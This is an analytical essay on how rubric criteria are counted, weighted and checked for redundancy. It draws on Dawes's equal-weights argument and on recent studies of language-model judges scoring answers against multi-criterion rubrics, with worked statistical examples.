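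Dewberry concludes that employers should stop using these centres to measure competencies, the usual business term for dimensions. That seems right for reports on individual strengths and weaknesses, at least when managers do the rating. The centres can still be useful for hiring because their overall ratings predict job performance, presumably because they reflect general performance and performance in the exercises. An employer with time for more assessment would probably learn more from adding another exercise than from rating a sixth dimension.

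### Where the advice to use five to seven criteria comes from

Universities often tell teachers how many criteria a rubric should have. Illinois State University's *Creating Effective Rubrics* (updated October 2025) recommends five to seven, with three to five levels each. It says that a longer rubric can overwhelm students and graders, make marking cumbersome and reduce reliability. The limit is one of four "evidence-informed principles" that the guide credits to two reviews of research on rubrics.

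Neither review recommends a specific number of criteria. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) covers 20 articles, mainly on how students and teachers regard rubrics, whether rubrics help students learn, and whether markers agree. Its sample rubric has five criteria, but the review does not compare it with a shorter or longer one. Reddy and Andrade also found that few studies had looked at whether rubrics measure what they are supposed to measure. The other review says the number of criteria should depend on what students are meant to learn.

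Neither source has evidence that five to seven criteria work better than four or eight. The experiment with 3, 6 and 9 dimensions comes closer, but it supports using fewer dimensions and doesn't identify a best number. Five to seven is a sensible guess about how many criteria a marker will tolerate. It may be too many if the marker can distinguish only two qualities, and needlessly few if the criteria are simple facts, such as whether an essay has a bibliography.

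The limit also depends on whether a person or a formula combines the scores. A marker who must form an overall impression has to keep every criterion in mind, while a formula can add up thirty scores as easily as three. This is presumably why the British manual on options appraisal allows very long lists for complex decisions, and why developers can let a language model expand a rubric from 7 criteria to 20. But the criteria in a long list may still overlap so much that the effective number is only two.

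### Dawes's case for equal weights

Formulas can also combine measures better than people do. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did.

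The formula may not need carefully chosen weights. Dawes compared predictions made by human judgement, by equal weights, and by regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, with the regression weights tested on cases not used to choose them.

| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression weights |
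|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average human judge every time, though the figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students. Equal weights also beat regression except with the psychiatric patients. With too few cases, regression's weights partly fit chance patterns in the past data, and Dawes puts the minimum at 15 or 20 cases per measure. The Illinois data had nine students per measure, while the psychiatric data had 78 patients per measure.

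Equal weights require measures that are on a common scale and scored in the same direction. They then do well because changing the weights changes the totals surprisingly little.

Suppose an employer scores candidates on a written test, X, and an interview, Y, both standardised. One manager counts the interview double and uses X + 2Y. Another counts the test double and uses 2X + Y. If X and Y correlate at ρ, the two managers' totals correlate at

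(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

| Correlation between test and interview | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The managers disagree by a factor of four about the value of the test relative to the interview. But if the two scores correlate at 0.5, the managers' totals rank the candidates similarly. An equally weighted total, X + Y, would be even closer to each manager's total than those totals are to each other. In such cases a committee can avoid a long argument about weights.

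### Where equal weights go wrong

Dawes takes the list of measures as given, trusting experts to choose the right ones. But an expert can choose relevant measures and still include five for one quality and one for another. Weighting the measures equally then gives the first quality five times the total weight of the second.

Suppose the employer cares equally about technical skill and teamwork, which don't correlate. The list has five measures of skill, which all give the same score, and one of teamwork. Weighting all six equally cuts the effective weight of teamwork from 50% to under 4%, even though the resulting total still correlates at 0.83 with a total that gives skill and teamwork half the weight each.

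Suppose one candidate is one standard deviation above average in skill and two below in teamwork. Her total is (5 × 1 − 2) / 6 = 0.5. Another candidate is 0.3 above average in skill and 0.9 above in teamwork, so his total is (5 × 0.3 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.4. The employer hires the first, although weighting skill and teamwork equally would give her −0.5 and him 0.6. An employer can make this kind of mistake even when the correlation across all the candidates is high.

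Weights also matter more when the qualities correlate negatively, as they often do on a shortlist. After the options that are worse in every respect are removed, the rest tend to be better on one quality and worse on another. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 between the test and the interview reduces the agreement between the two managers' totals to 0.50.

Both problems arise in a case that Dawes presents as a success. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be more likely to stop someone from firing back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond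 and Adelman suggested weighting the three ratings equally.

The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were "almost perfectly confounded", meaning that they rose and fell together. Equal weights on the three dimensions therefore gave avoiding harm two-thirds of the nominal weight and stopping effectiveness one-third. A city may care separately about the person shot and the people nearby, so this is not necessarily double counting. But someone who wanted effectiveness and harm to count equally would have needed unequal weights on the three dimensions.

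The bullet that Denver adopted was better than its old one on all three dimensions, so replacing the old one made sense whatever the weights. But eight of the available bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other bullet was at least as good on both effectiveness and harm and better on one. Under any sensible weights, the best bullet was one of these eight. Which one depended on how much avoiding harm counted, and the policymakers had failed to agree on that.

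## A model judge whose five criteria behave almost as one

Dawes wanted experts to score separate features and a formula to combine the scores. Developers who use one language model to judge another's answers often ask the judge to do both, by scoring each criterion and then giving an overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that such judges gave nearly interchangeable scores on most of the criteria, and that for some judges the scores explained very little of the verdict. The first finding is sound for three of the five criteria. The second is also real, but some of it may come from judges following their instructions.

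### Five criteria and an overall verdict

The study used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people asked language models on Chatbot Arena. For each question, the judge compares an answer from the model under test with one from a fixed baseline model, in this case an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The judge chooses one of five verdicts, from "much better" through a tie to "much worse", which become scores from 1 to 5.

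The standard benchmark asks only for an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues first asked for a verdict on each of five criteria:

- **Correctness:** the facts are right, there are no typos, and the answer follows the user's instructions, including those about style.
- **Completeness:** the answer contains everything its audience needs to understand it.
- **Safety:** if a full answer could cause harm or break the law, the model answers only the safe parts.
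- **Conciseness:** the answer leaves out unnecessary detail.
- **Style:** the writing is varied, creative and conversational, without long lists or stock introductions.

The instructions told the judge not to mix the criteria. After scoring all five, it had to consider how much each one mattered for the question at hand, and only then give the overall verdict.

The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-R1-32B. All are now well behind the best models. In the main comparison they judged about a dozen models. Most were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but the set also included OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, and a later version of GPT-4, so some models were far better than others at nearly everything.

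### Regressing the verdict on the scores

The first diagnostic, which Feuer and colleagues call schematic adherence, is a regression. It finds the weights that best predict the overall verdict from the five scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case good style counts for more when an answer is also correct. It explained only another two to four percentage points of the variation. The table shows the variation that neither version explained.

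| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The unexplained share averages 61% across the eight runs behind this table. Feuer and colleagues report about 55%, apparently because their average also includes a converted ranking, for which the unexplained share is zero.

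Some of the unexplained variation may come from errors in extracting scores from the judges' replies. When the software could not find a score in a reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for about 13% of DeepSeek's scores in the main comparison but fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the software found the verdict but missed the scores, the verdict would appear not to depend on the judge's scores.

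### Alpha, cross-loadings and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The second diagnostic is an index of "psychometric validity". It combines how consistent a criterion's scores are from question to question with how much the criterion differs from the others.

The measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For one criterion and n questions,

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the scores on each question / variance of the total score)

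The variances measure how much scores differ across the models being judged. If the models that score well for style on one question also score well on the others, the models' totals differ a lot and alpha approaches 1. With standardised scores, alpha equals the Spearman–Brown reliability.

Correctness, completeness and style reached an alpha of about 0.90 or more with every judge. An alpha this high doesn't require scores on different questions to be strongly correlated, because alpha rises with the number of questions. With 500 questions, it reaches 0.90 when the average correlation between pairs of questions is only 0.018.

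To measure distinctness, the index first uses factor analysis, which models the correlations between scores as the result of a few underlying factors. A criterion's loading on a factor shows how strongly the two are related, and a cross-loading is its loading on a factor that mainly belongs to another criterion. The index divides each criterion's loading on its own factor by its largest cross-loading. It gives no credit for a ratio of 1 or less and full credit for 2 or more.

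The other measure of distinctness is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio:

HTMT = average correlation between questions scored on different criteria / √(average correlation within the first criterion × average correlation within the second)

Suppose models' correctness scores on any two questions correlate at 0.20, and so do their style scores. If correctness on one question correlates with style on another at 0.19, the ratio of 0.19 to 0.20 is 0.95. A model's style score on one question then predicts its correctness on another almost as well as its correctness score on the first question does. Researchers conventionally treat a ratio above 0.85 as a sign that two criteria are not distinct.

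Feuer and colleagues ignore the signs of the correlations when they calculate the ratio. With so few models, this can make distinct criteria look more alike than they are, because the correlation between two unrelated sets of a dozen scores has an average size of about 0.25 by chance.

The index rescales alpha so that 0.70 gets no credit and 0.95 gets full credit. It averages the rescaled alpha with the combined score for distinctness, and reduces the result if the judge often failed to give a usable score. A judge that gave the same score on every criterion could therefore get 0.5 out of 1, with full marks for consistency and none for distinctness. A judge that separated the criteria perfectly but had an alpha of 0.70 would also get 0.5.

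The two halves of the index can also move in opposite directions, because alpha rises with redundancy. If a judge's general impression favours the same models on every question, it raises the alpha of all five criteria while making them harder to tell apart. A developer would learn more from separate scores for consistency and distinctness.

### How scores can agree and still not explain the verdict

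In the main comparison, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. One might expect five scores that agree so well to predict the verdict, but they need not. If every pair of m criteria correlates at ρ, and each criterion correlates with the verdict at r, then

share of the verdict explained = r² × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the effective number of criteria. Five criteria that correlate with one another at 0.93 are equivalent to only 1.06 uncorrelated ones. If each correlates with the verdict at 0.3, all five together explain 9.5% of its variance, compared with 9% for one alone. Five uncorrelated criteria would explain 45%. A judge could therefore score the same impression five times and then base the verdict on something else.

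Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges depart from their rubric. But the instructions told the judges to change the weights from question to question, and any such change appears as unexplained variation in a regression with one fixed set of weights.

How much changing weights matter depends on the correlations. In the most extreme case, a judge picks one criterion at random for each question and copies its score as the verdict. If the five scores have the same mean and spread, the regression explains (1 + 4ρ)/5 of the variation in verdicts. At ρ = 0.93 that is 94%, so changing weights could hardly explain why 60% or 90% of the variation in a judge's verdicts is unexplained. At ρ = 0.24 the regression would explain only 39%, and a judge that followed its instructions exactly might look erratic.

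### Correlations across models and across single answers

Here ρ should be the correlation across single answers, because the regression uses single judgements. Feuer and colleagues do not state whether their figure of 0.93 comes from single answers or from each model's average scores, and the two correlations can differ greatly.

Suppose that 3% of the variation in single scores comes from some models being better than others at everything, while the other 97% is unrelated from one criterion to the next. Across single answers, two criteria then correlate at only 0.03. Averaging each model's scores over 500 questions reduces the unrelated part to 0.97/500, so the averages correlate at

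0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97/500) = 0.94

Criteria that have almost nothing in common on a single answer can therefore look interchangeable in a comparison of models.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much of the same team, shows this happening. It used the same five criteria and compared models' average scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

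They also ran a factor analysis on 12,000 single judgements by GPT-4o. It found three factors, which they named quality, accuracy and brevity. To recover the correlation between two criteria, one multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds the products. For correctness and completeness, that is 0.81 × 0.84 + 0.57 × 0.36 − 0.10 × 0.31 = 0.85. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| | Completeness | Style | Safety | Conciseness |
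|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Completeness | | 0.90 | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| Style | | | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| Safety | | | | −0.03 |

Correctness, completeness and style are almost one criterion here, equivalent to about 1.1 uncorrelated ones. Safety and conciseness are more distinct, so the five together are equivalent to about 2.5. Safety hardly correlates with anything across single answers, although across models its average scores correlate with the overall scores at 0.73.

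The 0.93 probably describes averages over models, since no pair reaches it in the single judgements, but the 2025 study used different judges, so this is not certain. If it is right, the average correlation across single answers may be closer to the 0.24 in this table, and part of the unexplained variation may come from judges changing the weights as instructed. Such changes are unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek's 90%.

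The low correlations for safety don't prove that the judge measures safety well. Few questions raise a safety issue, so most answers tie on safety, and a score that hardly varies cannot correlate much with anything. The conciseness scores are better evidence that the judge can tell criteria apart, because they correlate negatively with completeness, as one would expect if longer answers contain more.

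If a developer standardised these five scores and added them with equal weights, correctness, completeness and style would together have a nominal weight of 60% but an effective weight of 81%. Conciseness would fall from a nominal 20% to an effective 4%. The extra weight on the first three would be double counting if the judge cannot distinguish them. It would be mostly harmless if correct answers tend to be complete and well written.

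Changing one quality of an answer at a time can help separate these explanations. In the 2024 study, Feuer and colleagues altered the top-scoring model's answers and asked for new verdicts. A sarcastic tone cut the model's overall score by 96%, while getting an important fact wrong cut it by only 13%. They conclude that judges care more about style than truth. They may be right, but the comparison is uneven because they rewrote the whole answer to make it sarcastic and changed only one fact to make it wrong. It would also help to know whether the false fact lowered only the correctness score or the completeness and style scores too.

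Averaging probably also explains why the criteria account for 99.8% of the variation in overall ratings after Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into Elo ratings. Each rating summarises about 1,000 verdicts, so most of the random error cancels. In the 2025 study, Feuer and colleagues argue instead that the conversion hides uncertainty by forcing the models into a consistent order. But Arena-Hard Auto compares every model only with the baseline, so the data contain no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With only a dozen models, a regression on five criteria would also explain about half the variation in random numbers.

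### Asking about one criterion at a time

A language model generates each word partly from the words before it, so when it scores five criteria in one reply, the first score can influence the rest. Asking about each criterion separately removes this influence but may not remove the halo effect, because the same model still reads the same answer each time.

Feuer and colleagues tried scoring correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed a lot, but the models stayed in roughly the same order, so the researchers concluded that joint scoring had not caused the faults. That conclusion is too strong, because a ranking based on averages can stay the same while the correlations between criteria across individual answers fall. A better test would compare those correlations under joint and separate scoring, as Lai and colleagues did with human markers.

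Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND tested whether scoring each criterion separately makes the final grade more accurate. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, they compared several ways of using a model to grade text, with experts' grades as the standard. In the simplest, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score.

For 235 school essays, they also had a model split the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria. For 48 answers to biology questions, they had the judge check each item on the experts' list in a separate call, then added up the results. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the scale.

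| Judge | Essays, one score | Essays, split criteria | Biology, one score | Biology, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Splitting the essay rubric made every judge less accurate. On biology, item-by-item scoring made the three smaller models more accurate and the two larger ones slightly less accurate, though only Haiku's gain is large compared with the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. But the same method made all five models less accurate on DNA-ordering tasks.

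These results give good reason not to assume that more structure makes grades more accurate. They are weaker evidence against separate scoring itself, because the split rubric also had new wording, and an algorithm chose its weights using 85 artificial examples. They also don't show whether separate scoring makes criteria more distinct, because the experts gave each essay one overall grade, and a judge can match that grade without being able to tell style from correctness.

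*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that makes a separate call for each criterion by default, to reduce the halo effect. The main experiments don't compare this with scoring all the criteria in one call, but they include 100 chatbot conversations that would suit such a test, because the qualities being scored were designed to conflict. For example, a reply may be natural but factually wrong, so a judge that relies on a general impression will get some of the scores wrong.

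Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the reference labels on factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness, it matched the labels exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The judge evidently distinguishes these criteria to some extent. But a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so human readers might disagree with some of the labels.

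### Results from newer judges

Scoring each criterion before giving a verdict makes little difference to how well newer judges predict people's preferences. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, gave three judges seven sets of criteria and asked which of two answers people had preferred. The judges either gave a verdict straight away or scored every criterion first. As in the biology test, the smallest model gained most from scoring first. Averaged over the seven sets, accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, and by 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but fell by 0.6 for Kimi K2.5, the largest.

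Roy and colleagues also estimated how many independent dimensions each set of criteria had when DeepSeek-V3 did the scoring. One set of 20 criteria had 15 dimensions and another set of 4 had 3, so these criteria did not behave as one. But many of the criteria apply only to certain requests. In another set of 20, which had 10 dimensions, the average criterion applied to 3% of prompts. Criteria that rarely apply to the same answer have little chance to correlate, so a high number of dimensions doesn't show that the judge can separate correctness from style when both apply.

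The range of models under test also matters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured how much of the variation in judges' scores came from differences between the models on four sets of test items. For ten current frontier models, the share was only 1.9% to 4.2% on three of the sets. Comparing models this close would test more fairly whether a judge can separate criteria than a comparison that includes OPT-125M, but only if the researcher uses single answers rather than averages. With averages, a share of 3% is enough to produce a correlation of 0.94.

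A judge's strictness is easier to change than its accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to questions were accurate. Changing the instructions rarely affected how often the judges were right, but more detailed instructions reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Feuer and colleagues saw a similar shift when they separated the criteria. A developer who switches from joint to separate scoring should therefore rescore the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

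Changing the criteria may barely affect a model's overall score. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 questions from a newer version of Arena-Hard. Replacing the benchmark's usual criteria with ones that put accuracy first moved the overall score by only half a point out of 100, but it changed the result on 26.9% of questions, for example from a win to a tie.

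Most of those changes were random, because about 20% of results changed when Yorke repeated a run with the same instructions. The new criteria added 6.7 percentage points. The choice of criteria matters little for deciding which of these two models is better, but it does matter to someone who uses the individual verdicts to train a model, who should also run the judge more than once.

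## Checking the wording of a rubric for duplicates

A language model may give similar scores on two criteria because it fails to distinguish them, or because the rubric lists the same requirement twice. Evaluators can find such duplicates by reading the rubric, before there are any answers to score. The hard part is deciding how similar two criteria must be before one should be removed.

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight faults in rubrics, including redundancy. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, stopping when further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault. A later version, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, lists nine faults, again including redundancy, and adds an experiment in which the researchers deliberately introduced the faults.

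### Two tests for a redundant criterion

The catalogue calls two or more criteria redundant when they "substantially evaluate the same underlying requirement", so that a rubric rewards or penalizes one behaviour several times. Its example is an essay rubric with five points for clear writing, five for clarity of prose and five for being easy to understand.

Two tests can show whether a criterion duplicates another. The main one is whether the second criterion adds a different signal or rewards the same property again. The other is to imagine removing a criterion. If the rubric would still evaluate the same things and only the points would change, the criterion is redundant. Criteria that are merely related pass both tests. For example, a report can contain citations that don't support its claims, so a rubric can reasonably have one criterion for including citations and another for whether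 they support the claims.

Suppose a bakery owner wants a memo recommending one of three flour suppliers, and provides a table of their prices and delivery times. Hill Farm is the cheapest. The rubric has five items:

| Item | Points | Does it add a signal? | What would removing it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names Hill Farm as the cheapest supplier | 3 | Not if item 2 stays | Only points |
| 2. States that Hill Farm has the lowest price | 3 | Not if item 1 stays | Only points |
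| 3. Gives all three prices correctly | 2 | Yes | The check on the other two suppliers' prices |
| 4. Gives the recommended supplier's price correctly | 2 | Yes, a small one | Almost only points |
| 5. Explains how delivery times affect the choice | 4 | Yes | The only check on delivery |

Items 1 and 2 are duplicates by either test, and the owner can delete one of them. Deleting one can change which memo wins. Suppose one memo omits delivery times but gets everything else right, while another copies the prices correctly and discusses delivery but names the wrong supplier as cheapest. Under the full rubric, the first memo scores 10 points and the second scores 8. Without item 2, the first scores 7 and the second still scores 8.

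The tests give different results for item 4. A memo with all three prices right must have the recommended supplier's price right, so removing item 4 leaves nothing unchecked. But item 4 adds a signal, because it distinguishes a mistake about the recommended supplier from a mistake about a supplier the owner won't use. A memo loses four points for the first mistake and two for the second, which seems reasonable.

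Item 4 would probably still count as redundant under the catalogue's definition, which includes criteria that another criterion fully covers. Yet the catalogue exempts prerequisites, such as compiling before passing tests, even though passing the harder check also guarantees passing the easier one. The logic is the same in both cases, so the reader has to judge whether the easier criterion measures something that deserves its own points.

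For a long rubric, the removal test is more practical than comparing every pair. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 20 removals, compared with 190 pairwise comparisons. Considering the whole rubric each time also catches a criterion that repeats several others at once, such as the on-balance judgement in the Western Australian writing test.

### How often rubrics repeat themselves

Experts found redundant criteria in 26.3% of the human-written rubrics and 23.3% of the machine-written ones that Qi and colleagues analysed. These percentages appear to represent 5 of 19 rubrics and 7 of 30. With so few rubrics, the overall rate could plausibly be from 15% to 38%, and there is no sign of a real difference between the two groups.

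The experts agreed fairly well about this fault. Any two gave the same verdict on 86.7% of rubrics on average, with a kappa of 0.70. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Language models were worse at finding it. Qi and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged rubrics that have the fault with the share of faulty rubrics that the model flags. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.64 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.42. Flagging every rubric would have given about 0.4.

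Statistics that ignore the wording were little help either. The rate at which judges using a rubric agreed with one another and the variation in its scores distinguished redundant rubrics from the others only slightly better than chance.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the catalogue to medical benchmarks, including one with 1,215 mental health conversations, each with its own rubric. The language model GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 8.8% of these rubrics as redundant. In a sample of 200, it flagged 17 and another model, Qwen3.8 27B, flagged 7, but only 5 rubrics were on both lists.

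The lower rate may be partly due to the rubrics being short. They have about four criteria each, so only about six pairs could overlap. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the overlap does, since a rubric counts as redundant whether it repeats two of four criteria or two of forty.

There is little direct evidence about the harm duplicate criteria cause. Qi and colleagues found that judges were somewhat more likely to disagree with human preferences when a rubric had more faults. But the correlation was only 0.16, and the analysis combined all eight faults.

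Dixit and Hosseini's main experiment suggests a better method, although they used it to study a different fault, bundling several requirements into one criterion. They split each bundled criterion into items that shared its original points, then had the same model regrade the same answers. In their first tests, splitting criteria that asked for "at least one of the following" lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 percentage points. When they compared six models using a common grader, splitting did not change the ranking.

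A researcher could test a suspected duplicate by deleting it, giving its points to the criterion it seems to repeat, and regrading the answers. If the two criteria are duplicates, the scores should stay the same apart from the judge's random errors. Deleting the duplicate without moving its points would then show how much the double counting had affected the scores.

### Planting duplicates on purpose

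The experiment in *The Hitchhikers Guide* used 60 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. GDPval covers professional tasks, such as reviewing how paramedics treated heart attacks, and Terminal-Bench covers programming and other computer tasks. The researchers planted one kind of fault at a time in the rubrics, at set rates, and computed 17 measurements, or signals, before and after.

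The researchers planted duplicates by having a language model paraphrase some of the criteria. The model had to keep each criterion's boundary between passing and failing, but change the wording enough that a casual reader wouldn't notice the repetition. The researchers gave each copy the same weight as its original, then scaled all the weights to keep the total unchanged.

Duplicating half the criteria added an average of 7.3 criteria to each rubric. If all the criteria originally had equal weights, the duplicated half would now supply two-thirds of the total weight, as clarity and readability do in the essay example.

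The redundancy signal is the mean cosine similarity among pairs of criteria whose similarity is at least 0.8. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers, u and v:

cosine similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (√(u₁² + u₂² + …) × √(v₁² + v₂² + …))

It equals 1 when the numbers in one list are a constant multiple of those in the other. The paper does not explicitly state which lists it compares. They are probably ratings rather than representations of the wording, because the definition follows a description of a panel, played by a language model, that rates each criterion against each of the task's objectives.

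If so, the signal detects criteria that serve the same objectives, even if their requirements differ. Suppose the panel rates criteria from 1 to 4 against three objectives. One criterion gets 4, 1 and 1, and another gets 3, 2 and 1. Their similarity is 0.94, well above the threshold, but one might require a file to have the right format and the other to contain the right figures.

The redundancy signal rose when the researchers planted duplicates and did not change significantly for any other fault. The average rise was 0.64 times the standard deviation of the changes. The number of criteria was a much stronger sign, at 2.30, but only because the researchers knew how many criteria each rubric had before they added the duplicates. Someone reading an unfamiliar rubric with 22 criteria can't tell from the count whether all 22 are distinct or seven are copies.

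The redundancy signal also stayed flat as the researchers planted more duplicates, because it uses a mean, and ten pairs with a similarity of 0.95 have the same mean as one. The signal can suggest that a rubric contains duplicates, but it can't measure how serious the problem is. Adding up the weight of the criteria in similar pairs would be more useful.

Asking the panel to rate whether each criterion was essential did not reveal the duplicates. The ratings fell sharply when the researchers rewrote criteria to make them easy to game, but didn't change significantly when they added duplicates. A duplicate of an essential criterion seems as essential as the original, so an expert who approves a rubric one item at a time may approve both.

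A classifier that used all the signals named the planted fault in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly. These figures cover all eight faults, so neither is a success rate for duplicates. Duplication added about seven criteria, deletion removed about seven and bundling removed about four, while the other five faults left the number unchanged. If the classifier could compare each rubric with its clean version, it could identify duplication, deletion and bundling from the number of criteria alone.

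The experiment is a useful first check, because a redundancy signal that missed deliberate copies would be worthless. But it is weak evidence that the signal would find the overlap in real rubrics. A similarity measure should detect paraphrases, and real overlap is often less complete. The overlapping descriptions in the Western Australian rubric, for example, were not paraphrases of each other. A more convincing test would use the dozen rubrics in which experts had already found redundant criteria.

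### Rules against overlap

Some developers try to prevent double counting by adding a rule to the instructions for writing rubrics. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write and refine rubrics for training another model. Their instructions include the rule that "the same error from a model shouldn't be punished multiple times".

The same instructions also call for a criterion for every element of a perfect response, on the grounds that each approaches the answer "from a slightly different angle". They advise splitting most criteria that contain the word "and". Both recommendations are reasonable, but they produce more criteria and so more chances for overlap.

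One of the paper's examples seems to break the rule against double punishment. The task is to diagnose a girl with cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. The first rubric has nine criteria and gives three points for the correct diagnosis. The refined version has twelve, and one of the new criteria gives three points for avoiding an incorrect primary diagnosis. A response with the wrong diagnosis now loses at least 6 of 27 points, or 22%. Without the new criterion, it would lose 3 of 24, or 12.5%.

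A response that offers no diagnosis fails the first criterion but passes the second. A doctor might well want this difference, because a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than none. But the rubric doesn't include that reason, so a reader can't tell whether the extra penalty for a wrong diagnosis is deliberate.

When Zhang and colleagues refined their healthcare rubrics, 4.4% of the changes removed redundancy. The rule against redundancy evidently had some effect, but a model can follow it inconsistently. In *APTER*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add separate checks. Experts merge redundant criteria in a reusable list, and a language model then checks each rubric built from that list for redundancy. Each rubric item also keeps the identifier of its source criterion, so a reviewer could start by comparing items that share an identifier.

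### Repetition as a sign of importance

All these methods treat repetition as a fault, but *Many Voices, One Reward* treats it as evidence, so its system deletes only exact copies. One language model writes the criteria in five roles: a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist.

The case for leaving duplicates in a rubric is strongest if the criteria come from independent sources. Suppose five people who can't confer each list what they would check in some medical advice. Four include a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, and one includes a table of contents. The number of lists that include a requirement is good evidence of how much it matters, and perhaps better evidence than any one person's weight on a scale from 1 to 3. An editor who merges the four warnings into one loses that evidence, and may also merge criteria that differ in important ways. Keeping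 the warnings separate also means that if a judge misreads one, it may still score the other three correctly.

The paper tested this by having a language model merge similar criteria, then measuring how well the resulting rubrics identified the better answers. Merging lowered accuracy for all five models tested, by 5 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark, RewardBench 2, and by 8 to 14.6 points on another, JudgeBench.

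The merging also discarded information about importance, so this result is weaker evidence for keeping the repetition than it looks. The model had to keep only the highest weight among the duplicates, so four warnings with a weight of 3 each went from a combined weight of 12 to a weight of 3. The paper did not test the obvious alternative of merging them into one criterion with a weight of 12.

Under the merging instructions, the model also had to delete both criteria when two contradicted each other, and return no more than 20. Each of the five roles typically wrote three to seven criteria, so there could be as many as 35 to merge. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from deleting criteria that were not duplicates.

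Ties may explain some of it too. RewardBench 2 counts a judgement as correct only if every good answer scores higher than every bad one, so a tie counts as a mistake. On JudgeBench, where guessing would be right half the time, one model's accuracy with merged criteria was only 43.7%, which suggests that ties counted as mistakes there as well. A longer list of yes-or-no criteria produces fewer ties, even if some are near-copies that the judge happens to score differently.

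Another comparison in the paper suggests that new criteria help more than repeated ones. With the smallest model, one general-purpose evaluator writing a single list scored 40.3% on RewardBench 2. Having it write five lists raised the score to 43.9%, while using the five roles raised it to 51.2%. The five lists from one evaluator presumably repeat one another a great deal, and they gave only a third of the improvement that the five roles did. One could object that repetition was not tested fairly because the lists are not independent, but this also applies to some extent to one model playing five roles.

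Repetition also reflects how easily a requirement comes to mind. Every role is likely to ask for clear language, while only the domain expert may know about a rare but fatal side effect. Counting each role's request separately would then give clarity five times as many criteria as the side effect.

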